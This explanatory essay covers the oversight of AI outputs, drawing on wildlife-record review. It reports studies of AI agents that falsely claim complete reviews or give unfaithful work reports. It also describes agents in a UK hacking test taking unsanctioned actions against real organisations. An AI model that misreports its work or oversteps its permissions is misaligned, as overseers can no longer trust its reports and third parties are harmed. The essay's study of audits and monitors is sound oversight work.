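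Gorbett and colleagues suggest an easy way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. A reviewer separately asks two models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models say yes to both questions, both have made a mistake. In the researchers' example, both models say yes to the false claim in 10 of 100 such pairs of questions, and in six of those they also say yes to the true one. The check finds those six errors but misses the other four, in which both models consistently give the wrong answer.

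### Agents that overstate their work

A reviewer who reads "red crown, barred back" assumes that the observer is at least trying to describe what they saw. People often assume the same of an AI agent's account of its own work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents based on 12 models to review sets of files, such as the code for a billing service, then checked the log of each run to see which files the agent had opened.

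In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, the agent either claimed in its final report that the review was complete or didn't mention the unopened files.

An agent's claim to have read everything is therefore weak evidence that it did. Agents falsely claimed a complete review in 409 runs and opened every file in only 366. Even if they claimed completeness in all 366 of those runs, only 47% of such claims would be true. Agents that made the false claim also missed planted faults at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

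Claims about unread files are only one kind of misreporting. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) sorted 339 false or unsupported claims into four categories: misreported observations, misattributed evidence, overstated success and faulty technical explanations.

For a reviewer, whether anything discourages false reports matters more than whether birdwatchers also exaggerate or whether anyone can prove that an AI agent intends to deceive. Smyth and colleagues deliberately left intent out of their definition. Mo argues that scientists accept each other's explanations partly because unreliable people lose their reputation and can face sanctions. An AI agent has no career to lose, and its answers to follow-up questions may not reflect what it did.

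A saved log can make up for much of this, because the office doesn't have to rely on the agent's summary. The test counted a file as opened if at least one distinctive line from it appeared in the log. This check is easy to automate but doesn't show that the agent read the whole file.

### What is an expert for when the model is the better judge?

The platforms send difficult records to experts because experts usually know more than the person who made the claim. In parts of theoretical physics, experts may no longer know more than the AI. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists, each with an answer that was easy to check but hard to guess. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access, solved 49 of them correctly.

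The researchers at first marked several more of the model's answers wrong. When they rechecked these with the specialists, they found subtle mistakes in the specialists' own solutions. After the specialists corrected their solutions, the model's answer turned out to be right in every case. Without this second check, the experts would have recorded correct answers as errors.

Dong (2026) found something similar in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* when testing an AI auditor on a mix of faulty scientific results and data and items that were supposed to be clean. Some of the auditor's apparent false alarms pointed to real defects that Dong had introduced by accident.

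The physicists' second look may have missed some mistakes. Chandra and colleagues describe re-examining answers that differed from the specialists' solutions, but an answer that matched a wrong solution would have been marked correct. Such a match is unlikely to happen by chance when answers are this hard to guess. But some specialists had used AI to help solve their problems, so the same error could have appeared in both the solution and the answer being checked.

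Physics calculations are a favourable case for AI, but an expert may still be the better judge of a company's market or a patient's wishes. Experts are also useful where the model is better. They settled the disputed physics answers by rechecking the solutions. A vote among people who trusted the original solutions could have confirmed the mistakes in them.

Experts can also explain what a question means. The model failed only on a problem that asked for an equation to produce a given curve. The person who wrote the problem had information the model lacked, and the solution depended on a loose reading of the wording. In Dong's tests on ordinary code, repeated readings by models from three families failed to flag 57 of 110 faulty programs. Two AI raters judged that in 44 of the 57, the instructions didn't settle what the program should do. The raters made these judgments afterward, and one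 of them was the agent that had run the study. If the judgments are roughly right, more reviewers wouldn't have helped much, because someone first needed to decide what the program should do.

Choosing what to work on is a third job for experts. When Chandra and colleagues asked agents for new research problems, they had the impression, which they did not measure, that the agents concentrated on details a physicist might find boring.

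Experts are less useful as a routine check on a better model. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared people's answers with those of GPT-5-mini. The model was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9% of items. Sending people exactly those items could have raised accuracy from 68.9% to about 78%. Sending them the items where the model was less confident raised it only to 69.3%, because the model's confidence was about the same whether its answer was right or wrong. The participants were recruited online, so experts might have corrected more of the model's errors.

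People aren't very good at deciding when to accept a model's advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten sets of judgements on subjects such as skin cancer and fake videos. When people disagreed with correct AI advice, they adopted it only 34% of the time. A system in which a person and the AI answer separately, and a second person breaks any tie, was more accurate than giving people AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

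However, the tie-breaker has a weakness. When the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received the AI's advice directly. The system still performed better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

The tie-break system can also be less accurate than a very good model alone. Suppose there are two possible answers, everyone's errors are independent, and people are right 70% of the time. If the model is right 77% of the time, the system is right 81% of the time. If the model is right 98% of the time, the system is right only 90% of the time, because two mistaken people can outvote a correct model. For the system to beat that model, the people would each need to be right more than 87.5% of the time.

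### A wrong dot on a map

Johnston and colleagues warn that even a low rate of false reports can considerably bias estimates of how many sites a species occupies, because one report is enough for a site to count as occupied. But a few false records in a well-watched county won't change a map of where a common species lives.

In an invented example, a map has 1,000 squares and a bird lives in 100 of them. Observers submit 50 checklists from each square, and 0.2% of the checklists from the 900 empty squares include the bird by mistake. About 86 of the empty squares will get at least one false report, so the bird will seem to live in almost twice as many squares as it does. More data makes this map worse, because with 500 checklists per square, about 570 of the empty squares will get at least one false report.

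The same arithmetic applies to AI agents that act on their own. If each action has a 0.2% chance of doing serious damage, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 500 actions will. A scientist can remove a false record or correct for it statistically, but neither method restores an archive that an agent has deleted.

Whether a finding carries over depends on how people use the output, not on whether an AI produced it. A company that uses AI to sort a million customer comments by topic can tolerate a lot of noise, as can researchers mapping a common bird. But some wildlife records, such as those of invasive species, must each be correct. The comparison with wildlife records is therefore reasonable for outputs that people count or average, and poor for payments, prescriptions and messages to strangers.

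### Time to wait

Britain's bird records committee took 25 years to accept the country's first Northern Harrier, and the delay did little harm. Slow review could do more harm when overseeing an AI agent, which can send an email or change a database in seconds.

The delay is partly a choice, since software can hold an email until someone approves it. That works well if the message isn't urgent and someone actually looks at it. But much of the value of agents comes from their speed, and an office that required a person to approve every action would lose most of that value.

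People can take longer to notice a problem than AI agents take to cause it, even during an official safety test. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes agents that took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a test of their hacking abilities. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (2026) dates the test to 25–28 July 2026. The problems lasted for days, and the institute's security team noticed them on the 28th because unusual data was leaving its systems. The institute had given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters, so the case is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use.

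Late correction works much better for stored documents. eBird runs each changed filter over its old records, and an office could do the same with last year's AI-written reports. It would also need to know who had received them.

### A worked example

Some of these conditions matter more than others in a system with a filter and human reviewers. Suppose an organisation's AI produces 1,000,000 outputs a month, of which 1%, or 10,000, are bad (all numbers here are invented). A filter flags 40,000 outputs, including 7,000 of the bad ones. Reviewers read all the flagged outputs and stop 90% of the bad ones among them.

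They stop 6,300 and let 700 through. Another 3,000 never reach a reviewer, so 3,700 errors remain. The table compares two improvements.

| | Bad outputs flagged | Bad outputs stopped | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 7,000 | 6,300 | 3,700 |
| Reviewers stop 95% instead of 90% | 7,000 | 6,650 | 3,350 |
| Filter catches 80% instead of 70% | 8,000 | 7,200 | 2,800 |

Better reviewers remove 350 more errors, and the better filter removes 900 more. Even perfect reviewers would miss 3,000 errors, because those errors are in outputs that no one sees.

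However, the better filter may have to flag 60,000 outputs to find the extra 1,000 bad ones. Reviewers would then have 50% more to read and might become less careful. The organisation would still stop more bad outputs than with the weaker filter, unless reviewers stopped less than 79% of the bad outputs flagged.

### How big an audit does this need?

To estimate the 3,000 missed errors, somebody has to audit a random sample of the 960,000 outputs that the filter didn't flag. Their true error rate is 3,000 ÷ 960,000, or 0.31%. For an estimate within 0.1 percentage points at the usual 95% confidence level, the sample size is:

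n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ E² = 1.96² × 0.0031 × 0.9969 ÷ 0.001² ≈ 12,000

Those 12,000 outputs would contain about 37 bad ones. The estimate of missed errors would still be fairly rough, ranging from about 2,000 to 4,000. Checking them would also add 30% to the number of outputs that people read. Halving the margin of error would take about 48,000 checks, more than the reviewers' whole queue. A sample of 1,000 would take much less work, but it would contain only about three bad outputs and have a 4% chance of containing none.

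*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) lets auditors choose the outputs that look most important or risky, but recommends selecting a portion at random, or in set proportions from each part of the organisation, so that they can follow trends. Auditors should also avoid taking hundreds of outputs from the same job, because if one bad instruction spoiled them all, auditors would learn little more from them than from a single output.

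The calculation assumes that auditors recognise every bad output, which is unlikely when only one in 320 is bad. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people search images for a target, such as a weapon in a bag. Making targets rare can raise the share that people miss from 10% to 30% or 40%, and it affects professionals and novices similarly. If auditors missed 30% of the bad outputs, they would find about 26 and estimate 2,100 missed errors instead of 3,000.

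Checking a report against its sources differs from searching an image, so the effect could be larger or smaller. In several of the experiments, it appeared only when people learned after each decision whether they had been right, and auditors may not get that feedback.

False alarms could distort the estimate even more. If auditors marked 1% of the good outputs as wrong, they would report about 120 errors that didn't exist, more than three times the number of real ones in the sample. A second person should therefore check every error the auditors report, which would add only about 150 checks. Having two people read the whole sample would also reduce missed errors, but it would double the work. Planting known errors would help measure how many the auditors miss, but it may not improve detection more than a second reader would. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test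 cases didn't improve detection over having two people screen the images.

### When the filter misses every error

The filter would miss all 10,000 bad outputs if they shared a form it can't detect. Dong tested a realistic example, using software that checked whether each number in a scientific report matched the results file and the log it came from. The software flagged all 49 reports with a mismatch, but none of the 25 in which the same wrong result appeared in the report, the results file and the log.

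If the organisation's filter has this weakness, it may still flag 40,000 outputs, but all of them will be good. The reviewers will do as much work as before but stop none of the 10,000 errors. Raising their accuracy to 95%, or even 100%, will make no difference. Their monthly figures would still look excellent, because they would show 40,000 outputs checked and no errors found.

A random audit would still work. The unflagged outputs now have an error rate of 1.04%, so a sample of 12,000 would contain about 125 bad ones, and a sample of 290 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. Because the mistake is repeated, once an auditor recognised the pattern, the organisation could write a rule for it and search all one million outputs.

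However, an auditor who only compared each report with its log would miss the errors too. Finding none in a sample of 12,000 outputs would suggest, at 95% confidence, that at most about 240 bad ones remained, when there were really 10,000. A larger sample would make the auditor even more confident in that false conclusion. The auditor has to check the reports against something the AI didn't write, for example by repeating the calculation from the original data.

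A second filter that works differently can also help. Dong's AI auditor flagged 23 of the 25 consistent errors that the matching software had missed, although in two of those cases it flagged something other than the actual fault. In a separate test, it flagged 2.9% of clean data. Suppose a similar auditor checked the organisation's 960,000 unflagged outputs, caught 92% of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 3% of the good ones. The reviewers would get 37,700 more cases, almost doubling their queue. If they still stopped 90% of the bad outputs they saw, the number of errors left would fall from 10,000 to 1,720.
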